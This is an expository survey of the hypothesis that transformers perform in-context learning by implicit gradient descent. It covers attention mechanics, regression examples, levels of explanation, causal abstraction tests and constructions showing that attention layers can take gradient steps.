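# Does in-context learning work by implicit gradient descent?

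## In-context learning, attention and linear regression

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to get better at a task from examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. From 2022 on, several papers proposed that the model does this by fitting a second, much smaller model to the examples as it processes the prompt, using gradient descent or a relative such as ridge regression (both are standard methods for fitting a model to data). The idea has been influential but remains unsettled. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of that field, still describes as debated the version in which each layer of the network performs one gradient step.

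### A prompt with examples in it

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" as an example of in-context learning. A capable language model continues with "dog", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. The two complete pairs are demonstrations, and "chien" is the query, the input the model must answer. Researchers call a prompt with a handful of demonstrations a few-shot prompt. Some also use "in-context learning" for any benefit a model draws from earlier text, but the argument about gradient descent concerns the narrower sense, learning a task from input-answer pairs.

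In-context learning became prominent with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave it 10 to 100 demonstrations per task, as many as would fit in the prompt, and never updated its weights. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

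They did not explain how this works, and named the explanation as a direction for future research. They also raised a lasting doubt about whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one it already knew from training. They expected the answer to vary by task, since a model could plausibly learn to unscramble words on the spot but must have learned to translate beforehand. In the French prompt above, the demonstrations may do little more than indicate which familiar task is wanted. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a theory on the idea of recognition, in which the model infers a hidden concept that the demonstrations share. This theory was already a competing explanation when the gradient-descent account appeared.

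### Transformers and attention

GPT-3 is a transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and one run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so earlier results stay available unless a later layer cancels them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

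Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP applies a linear map, a simple nonlinear function and a second linear map to the vector at a single position. Only attention combines information from different positions, so any information about the demonstrations that the model uses to answer the query must have passed through attention. This is why most of the theory is about attention.

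Write $h_j$ for the residual-stream vector at position $j$. An attention head, the basic unit of an attention layer, multiplies $h_j$ by three matrices of trained weights to get a query vector, a key and a value:

$$q_j = W_Q h_j, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j.$$

(The words clash here. Every position has a query vector $q_j$, whereas the query of a prompt is the one input that still lacks an answer.) The dot product $k_i^\top q_j$ scores how well position $i$ matches position $j$. Softmax attention, the standard form, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values:

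$$\mathrm{Attn}(h_j) = \sum_i \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(k_m^\top q_j/\sqrt{d_k})}\; v_i .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. In a language model, the sums run only over positions up to $j$, so no token can use information from later ones. Another trained matrix $P$ maps the result back into the residual stream, $h_j \leftarrow h_j + P\,\mathrm{Attn}(h_j)$. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs.

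Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$\mathrm{LinAttn}(h_j) = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_j .$$

Two positions with scores 2 and −1 and values 10 and 4 illustrate the difference. Softmax (ignoring the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$) gives them weights of about 0.95 and 0.05 and returns 9.7, which has to lie between 4 and 10 because it is an average. Linear attention returns $2\cdot 10 - 1\cdot 4 = 16$. Doubling $q_j$ doubles the output of linear attention, but only moves the output of softmax attention closer to the best-matching value. This proportionality makes linear attention convenient for theory about linear functions. But pretrained language models like GPT-3 use softmax, so a theorem about linear attention needs a further argument before it applies to them.

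The second way of writing linear attention, with the sum in brackets, matters most for what follows. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, stress that the bracket is itself a matrix of weights. The prompt determines it, the head applies it to $q_j$, and it is gone when the prompt is gone. (They and others also use "linear attention" for variants that replace the exponential with another function and keep the normalisation. The plain form above is the one that the gradient-descent papers mostly analyse.)

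### The regression problem

Linear regression is a much better task than translation for finding a learning algorithm. The right answers are known, as are several ways to compute them, whereas nobody can write down the correct way to learn French from two words.

A prompt now consists of $N$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $x_i$ is a vector with $d$ entries and each answer $y_i$ is a single number, followed by a query $x_{\text{query}}$. A linear model with weight vector $w$ predicts $w^\top x$ for an input $x$. This $w$ is the inner model, the small thing that the transformer supposedly fits during its forward pass. It is separate from the transformer's own weights, for which the usual symbol is $\theta$. The squared loss measures how badly $w$ fits the demonstrations:

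$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving $w$ a small distance in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the move, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_t^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

Each demonstration pulls $w$ along its own input $x_i$, in proportion to the current error on that demonstration. Starting from $w_0 = 0$, the errors are just $-y_i$, and the prediction after one step is

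$$w_1^\top x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}).$$

This is a sum of answers, each weighted by the dot product between its input and the query. Linear attention computes a sum of the same form, and the proofs that attention can carry out gradient descent start from this similarity.

The minimum of the loss also has a closed formula, which needs no steps at all. Stack the inputs as the rows of an $N \times d$ matrix $X$ and the answers in a column $y$. Least squares picks the $w$ with the smallest loss, and ridge regression minimises $\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$, in which the number $\lambda > 0$ sets a penalty on large weights:

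$$\hat w_{\text{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y, \qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With fewer demonstrations than dimensions the first inverse does not exist, because many different $w$ fit the data perfectly. The usual convention is then to take the shortest of them, which is also where gradient descent from zero ends up if the learning rate is small enough.

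An example with $d = 1$, demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and query 3 shows how these procedures relate. Least squares finds $w = 10/5 = 2$ and predicts 6. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ finds $w = 10/6$ and predicts 5. Gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ reaches $w = 0.5$ after one step and 0.875 after two, so it predicts 1.5 and then 2.625, and further steps bring the prediction closer to 6. Stopping early leaves $w$ too small, much as the ridge penalty does. With $\eta = 0.4$, gradient descent reaches $w = 2$ in one step. In one dimension, the right learning rate is enough to reach the least-squares solution in one step. In several dimensions, a single learning rate can do this for every problem only if the inputs are spread equally in all directions. Otherwise, gradient descent converges faster along some directions than others.

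Suppose the true $w$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in each entry, and each answer carries normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ makes the best possible prediction. This matters for reading the experiments because any system that predicts optimally on such data must agree with ridge regression, however it works internally.

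### Two kinds of training

Developers of a pretrained language model train it to predict the next token of ordinary text. For a text with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$, training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_1, \dots, z_t),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. Demonstrations and queries appear nowhere in this objective. In-context learning turns up unasked, perhaps because real text often contains the same small task several times in a row, as Brown and colleagues suggest.

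Garg and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on prompts made of regression problems instead of text. For each prompt, they drew a new random $w$ with 20 entries, drew random inputs, computed the answers $y_i = w^\top x_i$ and trained the model to predict every answer from the pairs before it. Over 500,000 training steps with 64 prompts each, the model met 32 million different values of $w$, so it could not do well by learning a single fixed $w$ and had to use the prompt. Regression-trained transformers of this kind are therefore trained only to learn in context.

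Papers set up the task differently, and this affects what their results mean. Garg and colleagues give $x_i$ and $y_i$ separate tokens, as text would. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) mostly joins them into one token $(x_i, y_i)$, puts a zero in the query's answer slot, and scores only the final prediction. With joined tokens, the network doesn't have to match each answer to its input, which makes it much easier to analyse but less like a language model.

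Both kinds of training are instances of meta-learning, which means learning a learning procedure. A slow outer process changes $\theta$ over many tasks, and a fast inner process adapts to the single task at hand. In older forms of meta-learning, a researcher writes the inner process by hand, for example as a few gradient steps, and the outer process tunes it, say by finding a good starting point or step size. With in-context learning, nobody writes the inner process. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes it as existing only implicitly, in the weights of the trained network. People train transformers by running gradient descent on $\theta$ in the outer process. The hypothesis is that the inner process also runs gradient descent, on something like $w$, during the forward pass.

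### How the idea arose

Most of the relevant ideas predate 2022. Schlag and colleagues had shown that linear attention is equivalent, apart from normalisation, to the "fast weight programmers" that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, in which one network writes the weights of another while it runs. They also designed a layer that looks up what its temporary matrix returns for a key and then writes only a correction. That correction is a gradient step on the squared error for that key and its value. So by 2021 they had built a network that did gradient descent in its forward pass by design. In February 2022, *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* showed that a linear layer trained by gradient descent behaves like the untrained layer plus attention over its training examples.

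Earlier work had not suggested that ordinary transformers arrive at something like this by themselves. In August 2022, Garg and colleagues supplied a test bed by studying which kinds of function a transformer can learn in context, but they left the mechanism open. In November, Akyürek and colleagues proposed that the network encodes a smaller model in its activations (the numbers it computes during a forward pass) and trains that model as new demonstrations come in. They set out to determine which textbook algorithm the network uses. The candidates included gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares.

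In a paper first circulated in December 2022, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns in context by gradient-based optimisation of a loss that it constructs from the prompt. They were more careful about scope in the text than in the title, "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent". They expected findings on transformers with only linear attention to explain a limited part of a complex process, and they allowed that other mechanisms may also produce in-context learning.

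In the same month, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to pretrained language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. They built on the dual form and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model's own weights on examples of a task. Both papers refer to gradient descent, but for von Oswald and colleagues the steps update a small regression model that exists only in the activations, while for Dai and colleagues the demonstrations act like an update to the language model's own attention weights.

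## What the hypothesis claims and at what level of explanation

The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent can mean several things, some of which could be true while others are false. Researchers sometimes cite evidence for one as support for another, so the exact wording of the main papers matters.

### What the papers propose

Von Oswald and colleagues formally hypothesize that in-context learning on auto-regressive tasks, in which a network predicts each item of a sequence from the earlier ones, is "implemented by gradient-based optimization of an implicit auto-regressive inner loss". The word "implemented" makes this a claim about how the network works, not just how well it predicts. "Gradient-based" is broader than "gradient descent". They report that trained networks with several layers beat plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the loss, and they treat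 this as a refinement of the hypothesis, not a problem for it. The hypothesis also covers auto-regressive tasks in general, although the experiments concern regression.

In the "implicit finetuning" that Dai and colleagues describe, the forward pass over the demonstrations produces "meta-gradients", and attention then applies these to the original model. They get there by dropping the softmax, after which the output of an attention head for a query vector $q$ splits into

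$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,q ,$$

where $W_0$ depends only on the text of the query and $\Delta W$ only on the demonstrations. This $\Delta W$ has the same form as the change that gradient training makes to a weight matrix. The word "gradient" rests on an analogy here. In real training the corresponding terms measure errors, and nothing in the formula requires the values in an attention head to measure an error.

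Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call the idea that in-context learning (ICL) mimics fine-tuning of the model itself by gradient descent (GD) the "strong ICL-GD correspondence". They point out that the regression papers instead use "gradient descent" to mean updates to a small inner model. Gradients of the language model itself are much more complex, and computing them normally requires a backward pass through the whole network.

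Versions of the claim also differ in which networks they cover. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the equivalence holds for any weights produced by ordinary pretraining and for any well-defined task. A single hand-built network is enough to prove the first hypothesis, which could be true even if no trained language model works this way.

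Regression-trained transformers are an intermediate case. Nobody sets their weights by hand, so they can show that training finds such solutions, but researchers test them on the same task they were trained on. Shen and colleagues count them as evidence for the existence claim only. As they state the universal claim, a single counterexample, in one model on one task, would refute it. They attribute this claim to Dai and colleagues, who wrote more cautiously that it is "reasonable to understand" in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Even if the universal claim is false, something like it may hold for some models on some tasks.

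### Three claims and what would count against them

Leaving aside which networks are meant, the published statements contain three different claims.

The outcome claim is that the model's predictions match those of a least-squares or ridge learner given the same demonstrations. Akyürek and colleagues measure this with the squared prediction difference, which is the squared gap between the two learners' predictions for the same query, averaged over many random prompts. Equal accuracy would not be enough, since two learners can be equally accurate but make different errors. The claim also has consequences that are easy to check. The formulas for least squares and ridge regression only use sums over the demonstrations, so shuffling the demonstrations must not change the prediction, and doubling all the demonstrations' answers must double it. Systematic failures on these checks, or a persistent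 gap on prompts the claim covers, would count against it.

The procedure claim is that the layers reach those predictions by taking successive gradient steps on an inner model. If so, something partway through the network should correspond to the inner model's current weights $w_t$, later layers should improve on it as the update rule prescribes, and changing it should change the later computation. A network could give perfect least-squares answers and still fail this test, for example if its intermediate states fit no sequence of gradient steps.

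The fine-tuning claim is that demonstrations in the prompt change the model's processing just as training its weights on them by gradient descent would. To test this, researchers can fine-tune a copy of the model on the demonstrations, give the copy only the query, and compare it with the original model given the full prompt. If the claim is right, the two should assign similar probabilities to the possible answers, and their activations should have shifted in similar ways.

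Two known differences make an exact match unlikely. Gradient descent on the average loss ignores the order of the examples, but Shen and colleagues find that a language model's answers depend on the order of its demonstrations. Training on one example at a time does depend on order, and Dai and colleagues used that form for their comparison. The other difference is what Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. In a forward pass, a layer can only use what earlier layers have computed, but the gradient for that layer's weights also depends on later layers. Moderate similarity is hard to interpret without a control, because two ways of disturbing the same network may look alike for reasons unrelated to learning. Deutch and colleagues got comparable similarity scores from untrained models, which cannot learn in context.

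These claims are largely independent. The procedure claim implies the outcome claim if the gradient steps run to convergence, but the converse is false. The fine-tuning claim could hold for a language model that classifies film reviews well but does linear regression badly.

### Marr's levels

In 1982, the vision neuroscientist David Marr proposed analysing information-processing systems at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps, which in a language model are the network's weights and units.

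One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, which is enough to explain why the order in which items are entered doesn't affect the total. The algorithmic level covers whether the machine stores numbers in decimal or binary, and the implementation level covers whether it uses gears or transistors. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) shows that machine learning has the same structure, using the example of a program that learned to play Atari games. An equation defines what the program should compute, and its learning rule is one of several designed to solve that equation.

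The outcome claim belongs to the computational level, since least squares and ridge regression define a right answer without specifying how to find it. The procedure claim is algorithmic. Which attention heads carry out the steps would be a question for the implementation level, although Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The fine-tuning claim fits these levels less neatly. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations is not the ideal solution to any stated problem, so the claim is best read as algorithmic, even when researchers test it by comparing outputs.

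The papers do not always keep to this division. Akyürek and colleagues cite Marr, and assign their comparison of predictions to the computational level and their search for intermediate quantities to the algorithmic level. But they also describe the comparison of predictions as identifying the "kind of algorithms" that the network implements, and they call it an algorithmic phase transition when larger networks come closer to a different textbook method. Shen and colleagues define "algorithmic equivalence" as the prompted model and the trained model giving the same output on every input, which in Marr's terms is a match at the computational level. This makes it easy to defend a claim about procedure with evidence for a claim about outcomes, for example by arguing that a transformer is running gradient descent because it answers 3.5 and gradient descent would too.

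Ku and colleagues recommend inferring a language model's algorithms from its behaviour, as cognitive psychologists have long inferred mental processes from reaction times and errors. They pay special attention to departures from the ideal solution, because these point to something the computational level cannot explain. The inference depends heavily on choosing inputs for which the candidate algorithms give different answers.

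### When different algorithms agree

Take a prompt with two demonstrations, in which the input $(1,0)$ has the answer 2 and the input $(0,1)$ has the answer 3. One gradient step from zero with learning rate 1, on the loss averaged over the two points, gives

$$w = \tfrac12\big[\,2\,(1,0) + 3\,(0,1)\,\big] = (1,\ 1.5).$$

Ridge regression with penalty 1 also gives the weights $(1, 1.5)$, because $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix and the formula therefore divides $X^\top y = (2,3)$ by $1+1$. Since the weights are the same, the predictions agree for every possible query, and no number of queries after these demonstrations would reveal which method a network had used.

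Whenever $X^\top X$ is a multiple $c$ of the identity, one gradient step gives $\frac{\eta}{N} X^\top y$ and ridge regression gives $\frac{1}{c+\lambda} X^\top y$, so a suitable learning rate makes them equal. Random inputs spread evenly in all directions come close to this condition when there are many more demonstrations than dimensions. So the prompts that are most natural to generate can be poor tests for distinguishing the two methods.

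Now the inputs overlap, with the answer 2 for $(1,0)$ and the answer 5 for $(1,1)$. The learning rate and penalty stay at 1, and the query is $(1,0)$.

| Method | Weights | Prediction for (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | (3.5, 2.5) | 3.5 |
| Ridge regression | (1.8, 1.6) | 1.8 |
| Least squares | (2, 3) | 2 |

Both demonstrations increase the first weight, and a single gradient step adds the two increases without correcting for their overlap. Ridge regression and least squares correct for it through the matrix inverse. No other learning rate would make one gradient step match this ridge solution, because the two weight vectors point in different directions. A poorly chosen query could still hide the difference, since one gradient step and ridge regression both predict −11 for $(9,-17)$.

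Well-chosen inputs can therefore rule out a specific procedure, such as one gradient step with a known learning rate, but they cannot establish that a network uses gradient descent. If gradient descent continues on the second prompt, its predictions for $(1,0)$ are 3.5, 2.25, 2.5, 2.31 and so on, approaching 2. After enough steps it agrees with least squares on every query, so the final answers cannot show whether a network took many small steps or solved the equations directly.

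### Explaining by what is optimal

Suppose a transformer trained on regression problems does predict like ridge regression. One explanation doesn't refer to any mechanism inside the network. When the regression weights and noise are normally distributed, ridge regression is the best possible predictor. Training rewards better predictions, so a network with enough capacity and training ends up close to it. (Garg and colleagues make the corresponding point about least squares for prompts without noise.) The same explanation implies that if the training data had been noisier, the network would behave as if it used a larger ridge penalty, whatever its internal mechanism.

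Several philosophers accept explanations of this type as genuine. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many optimality models do not accurately represent the causes of what they explain, and that in many contexts this independence from causes makes the explanation better. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* reaches a related conclusion about neuroscience, where many different biological mechanisms can carry out the same computation, so the details of any one mechanism explain little. Rusanen and Lappi argue that the mechanistic account of explanation cannot fully capture explanations at Marr's computational level.

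The approach has had success with in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a limited collection of tasks and compared them with two ideal predictors. In the regression case, one assumes the true $w$ is among those seen in training, and the other assumes it could be any draw from the underlying distribution, which amounts to ridge regression. The networks behaved like the first when trained on few tasks and like the second when trained on many. A formula with three fitted parameters predicted the networks' outputs in regression with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 (1 would be perfect), without access to their weights. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches from the general solution to the memorised one grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

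The same work shows a weakness of simple appeals to optimality. The memorising predictor almost always does better on the training data, so a network that simply did what was best for its training problem would memorise throughout, which is not what happens. Wurgaft and colleagues get the right result by adding a preference for simple solutions and a limit on how fast training data shifts the balance. These additions are plausible, but they are assumptions about the learner, so the explanation no longer depends on the problem alone.

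Optimality accounts also face more general objections. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which should identify what makes a difference to the result and help people control it. With an optimality account, we can predict what a change in the noise would do, but not what would happen if someone removed the fifth layer. One can also doubt that the account is free of causes, since training is a causal process and "because it is optimal" may just be shorthand for how training shaped the weights. If so, the account explains how the network came to give these answers but not how it produces them now.

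A match between outputs is not an explanation by itself. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes this point in psycholinguistics, arguing against treating a language model's estimate of how unexpected a word is as a theory of human language processing. In Marr's sense, a computational-level theory has to state the goal of the computation, why that goal is appropriate for the system, and the logic of the strategy for reaching it. The outcome claim can meet this standard for regression-trained transformers, because ridge regression is provably optimal for their training problem. No such proof exists for pretrained language models, because they are trained to predict text, so if one matched ridge regression, the match would itself need explaining.

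The dispute matters less if the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. Bokulich (2018), in *Searching for Noncausal Explanations in a Sea of Causes*, argues that causal and noncausal explanations of the same phenomenon are compatible, and this seems right here. Optimality can explain why the network gives ridge-like answers, but it can't support the procedure claim, because we would expect the same answers from any algorithm that solves the problem well. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly argues that a symbolic description of human thought can be useful at the computational level even if it is false at the algorithmic level.

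### What causal abstraction adds

Testing the procedure claim requires a standard for when a network implements an algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer one, partly to guard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's inner workings. Their theory describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

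$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that the maps cover, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after the intervention and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding one. In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as changing the algorithm and running it.

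The two prompts above can illustrate such a test. The hypothesis might be that a network takes two gradient steps and that certain activations in the middle encode the weights $w_1$ after the first. On the second prompt, $w_1$ is $(3.5, 2.5)$, the next step gives $(2.25, 2)$, and the prediction for $(1,0)$ is 2.25. An interchange intervention replaces those activations with the ones from a run on the first prompt, which encode $(1, 1.5)$. If the hypothesis is right, the next step starts from $(1, 1.5)$ but still uses the demonstrations of the second prompt. The errors are then −1 and −2.5, the new weights are $(2.75, 2.75)$, and the prediction should move to 2.75. If it stays at 2.25, those activations do not play the role of $w_1$.

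The intervention would establish more than reading $w_1$ out of the activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the information can be wrong. A probe (a small model trained to decode a quantity from activations) tests only whether the information is there, while the intervention deliberately makes it wrong to test whether later layers use it.

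The right activations may be hard to find. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, no position stores $w$ explicitly. Instead, each layer subtracts from every demonstrated answer the part that the inner model already accounts for. Setting $w_1$ to $(1, 1.5)$ in the second prompt would therefore mean setting the remaining answers to 1 and 2.5 and the running prediction for the query to 1. The right activations can be even harder to find in a trained network. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No group of its neurons matched the steps of the expected algorithm until the researchers rotated the space of activations. Most work on language models allows linear transformations like this one. If any transformation were allowed, the test could become too easy to pass. Philosophers have long had this worry about what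 it takes for a physical system to compute something.

Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim for large models as approximate causal abstraction. Researchers can report how often the network responds to an intervention as the algorithm would. The result depends on how precisely they specify the algorithm. A network might fail the test for gradient descent with a fixed learning rate but pass it for a method that rescales each step by the curvature of the loss. Whether that supports the hypothesis depends on whether the hypothesis is worded as "gradient descent" or "gradient-based".

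## Proofs that attention layers can carry out gradient descent

The procedure claim requires that a transformer layer be able to perform a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues found weights that make one layer of linear attention perform exactly one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. Akyürek and colleagues found a longer construction that works in a standard transformer, including its softmax. These constructions show only that suitable weights exist. In 2023 three groups proved that training very simple networks on regression problems favours such weights.

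### One layer, one step

The shorter construction depends on a piece of bookkeeping. Gradient descent normally leaves the data alone and changes $w$. Suppose a step changes $w$ to $w + \Delta w$. The new error on demonstration $i$ is

$$(w+\Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i \;=\; w^\top x_i - \big(y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i\big).$$

Keeping the old $w$ and subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each answer gives the same errors, and so the same loss, as updating the weights to $w + \Delta w$. A layer can therefore take the gradient step by changing the answers in the prompt, without storing $w$.

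Each token joins an input to its answer, $h_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the query token is $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. With the inner model starting at $w_0 = 0$, the matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I .$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and discard the answer, so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is just $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix does the opposite and returns $(0, -y_i)$. Linear attention multiplies values by scores and adds them up, so the layer adds to token $j$

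$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ -y_i\end{pmatrix} x_i^\top x_j \;=\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -\Delta w^\top x_j\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i .$$

This $\Delta w$ is exactly the first gradient step from zero. Every answer $y_j$ becomes $y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j$, as required. The same operation changes the query token's last entry from 0 to $-\Delta w^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which is the inner model's prediction with the wrong sign. The matrix that reads out the final answer can correct the sign.

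The learning rate is part of the trained matrix $P$, so it is the same for every prompt. Different weights can implement the same layer, because the output depends only on the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and multiplying one product by a number while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Any comparison of a trained layer's weights with the construction has to correct for this first.

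### Stacked layers, features and copying

Each additional layer with the same matrices takes another gradient step, so a stack of $K$ layers takes $K$ steps. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) prove this by induction in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*. Suppose that after $l$ layers the answer entry of demonstration $j$ holds $y_j - w_l^\top x_j$, the part of the answer that the inner model does not yet explain, and that the query's entry holds $-w_l^\top x_{\text{query}}$. The next layer computes $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w_l^\top x_i)\,x_i$, which is the next gradient step, and subtracts its effect from every entry, so the statement also holds after $l+1$ layers.

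The earlier example with overlapping inputs illustrates this. Its inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, their answers are 2 and 5, the learning rate is 1, and the query is $(1,0)$.

| | Entry for (1,0) | Entry for (1,1) | Entry for the query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | −1.5 | −1 | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| After layer 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −2.25 | 2.25 |

In the first layer, the query has a dot product of 1 with both inputs, so its entry changes by $-\frac12(2+5) = -3.5$. The demonstrations' answers also change. For instance, 2 becomes $2 - 3.5 = -1.5$, because the inner model now overshoots it by 1.5. The second layer uses these residuals in place of the answers, and the query's entry changes by $-\frac12(-1.5-1) = 1.25$. The resulting predictions, 3.5 after the first layer and 2.25 after the second, match those of gradient descent calculated directly.

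The construction can fail if the query token acts as a key for itself. This is harmless in the first layer, where the query's answer entry is 0 and contributes nothing. By the second layer the entry is −3.5, and if the query attended to itself, this entry would be corrected for as if it were another leftover. The prediction would then fall to 0.5 instead of 2.25. Ding and colleagues point out that the original construction did not take this into account.

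Gradient descent on a linear model may seem too weak to explain much in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues answer with a second proposition, in which an MLP first replaces each input $x_i$ by a vector of features $m(x_i)$. The attention layer then takes its gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w^\top m(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 .$$

If the true rule is $y = x^2$, no linear function of $x$ fits it. But if an MLP first turns $x$ into the pair $(x, x^2)$, the rule becomes linear in those features, and gradient descent can find the weights $(0,1)$. The features are part of the trained network and stay the same for every prompt, while the weights $w$ adapt. Allowing such features makes the hypothesis much more plausible for rich tasks but also harder to test, because a researcher who does not know the features cannot work out what the inner model should predict.

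Their third proposition shows that each input and its answer need not start out in the same token. A single attention layer, linear or softmax, can join them if the tokens carry position encodings (vectors that mark each token's place). The query at the position of $x_j$ matches only the next position, so the layer copies $y_j$ from there into the vector at the position of $x_j$. The gradient steps can start in the next layer. As written, the construction requires attending to a later token, which a causal language model cannot do. Reversing it, so that the position of $y_j$ attends back to $x_j$ and copies it, avoids this problem.

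### A construction from small operations

Akyürek and colleagues include the features that the construction above leaves out: softmax, MLPs, causal masking, separate tokens for inputs and answers, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. They use the residual stream as scratch memory and show that one transformer layer can perform any one of four operations on it.

- **mov** copies numbers from an earlier position. The position encodings make one attention score so large that the softmax puts practically all its weight there.
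- **mul** multiplies stored numbers or matrices. Nothing in an MLP multiplies directly, but its usual nonlinear function, GeLU, is curved near zero, and for small $a$ and $b$ the expression $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,[\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{GeLU}(a)-\mathrm{GeLU}(b)]$ is close to $ab$. For $a=b=0.1$ it gives about 0.0099.
- **div** divides, and borrows the division that layer normalisation already performs.
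- **aff** applies a linear map. It adds a large number first, so that GeLU works on the part of its curve that is almost straight, and takes the number away afterwards.

A short program of these operations performs one gradient step on one demonstration. It multiplies $w$ by $x_i$ to get a prediction, subtracts $y_i$, multiplies the error by $x_i$, scales the result and subtracts it from $w$. It then moves the new $w$ to the next position and multiplies it by the query. This construction writes $w$ in the residual stream, whereas in the other construction $w$ never appears. Whether a search for $w$ inside a trained network succeeds could therefore depend on which version of gradient descent the network used.

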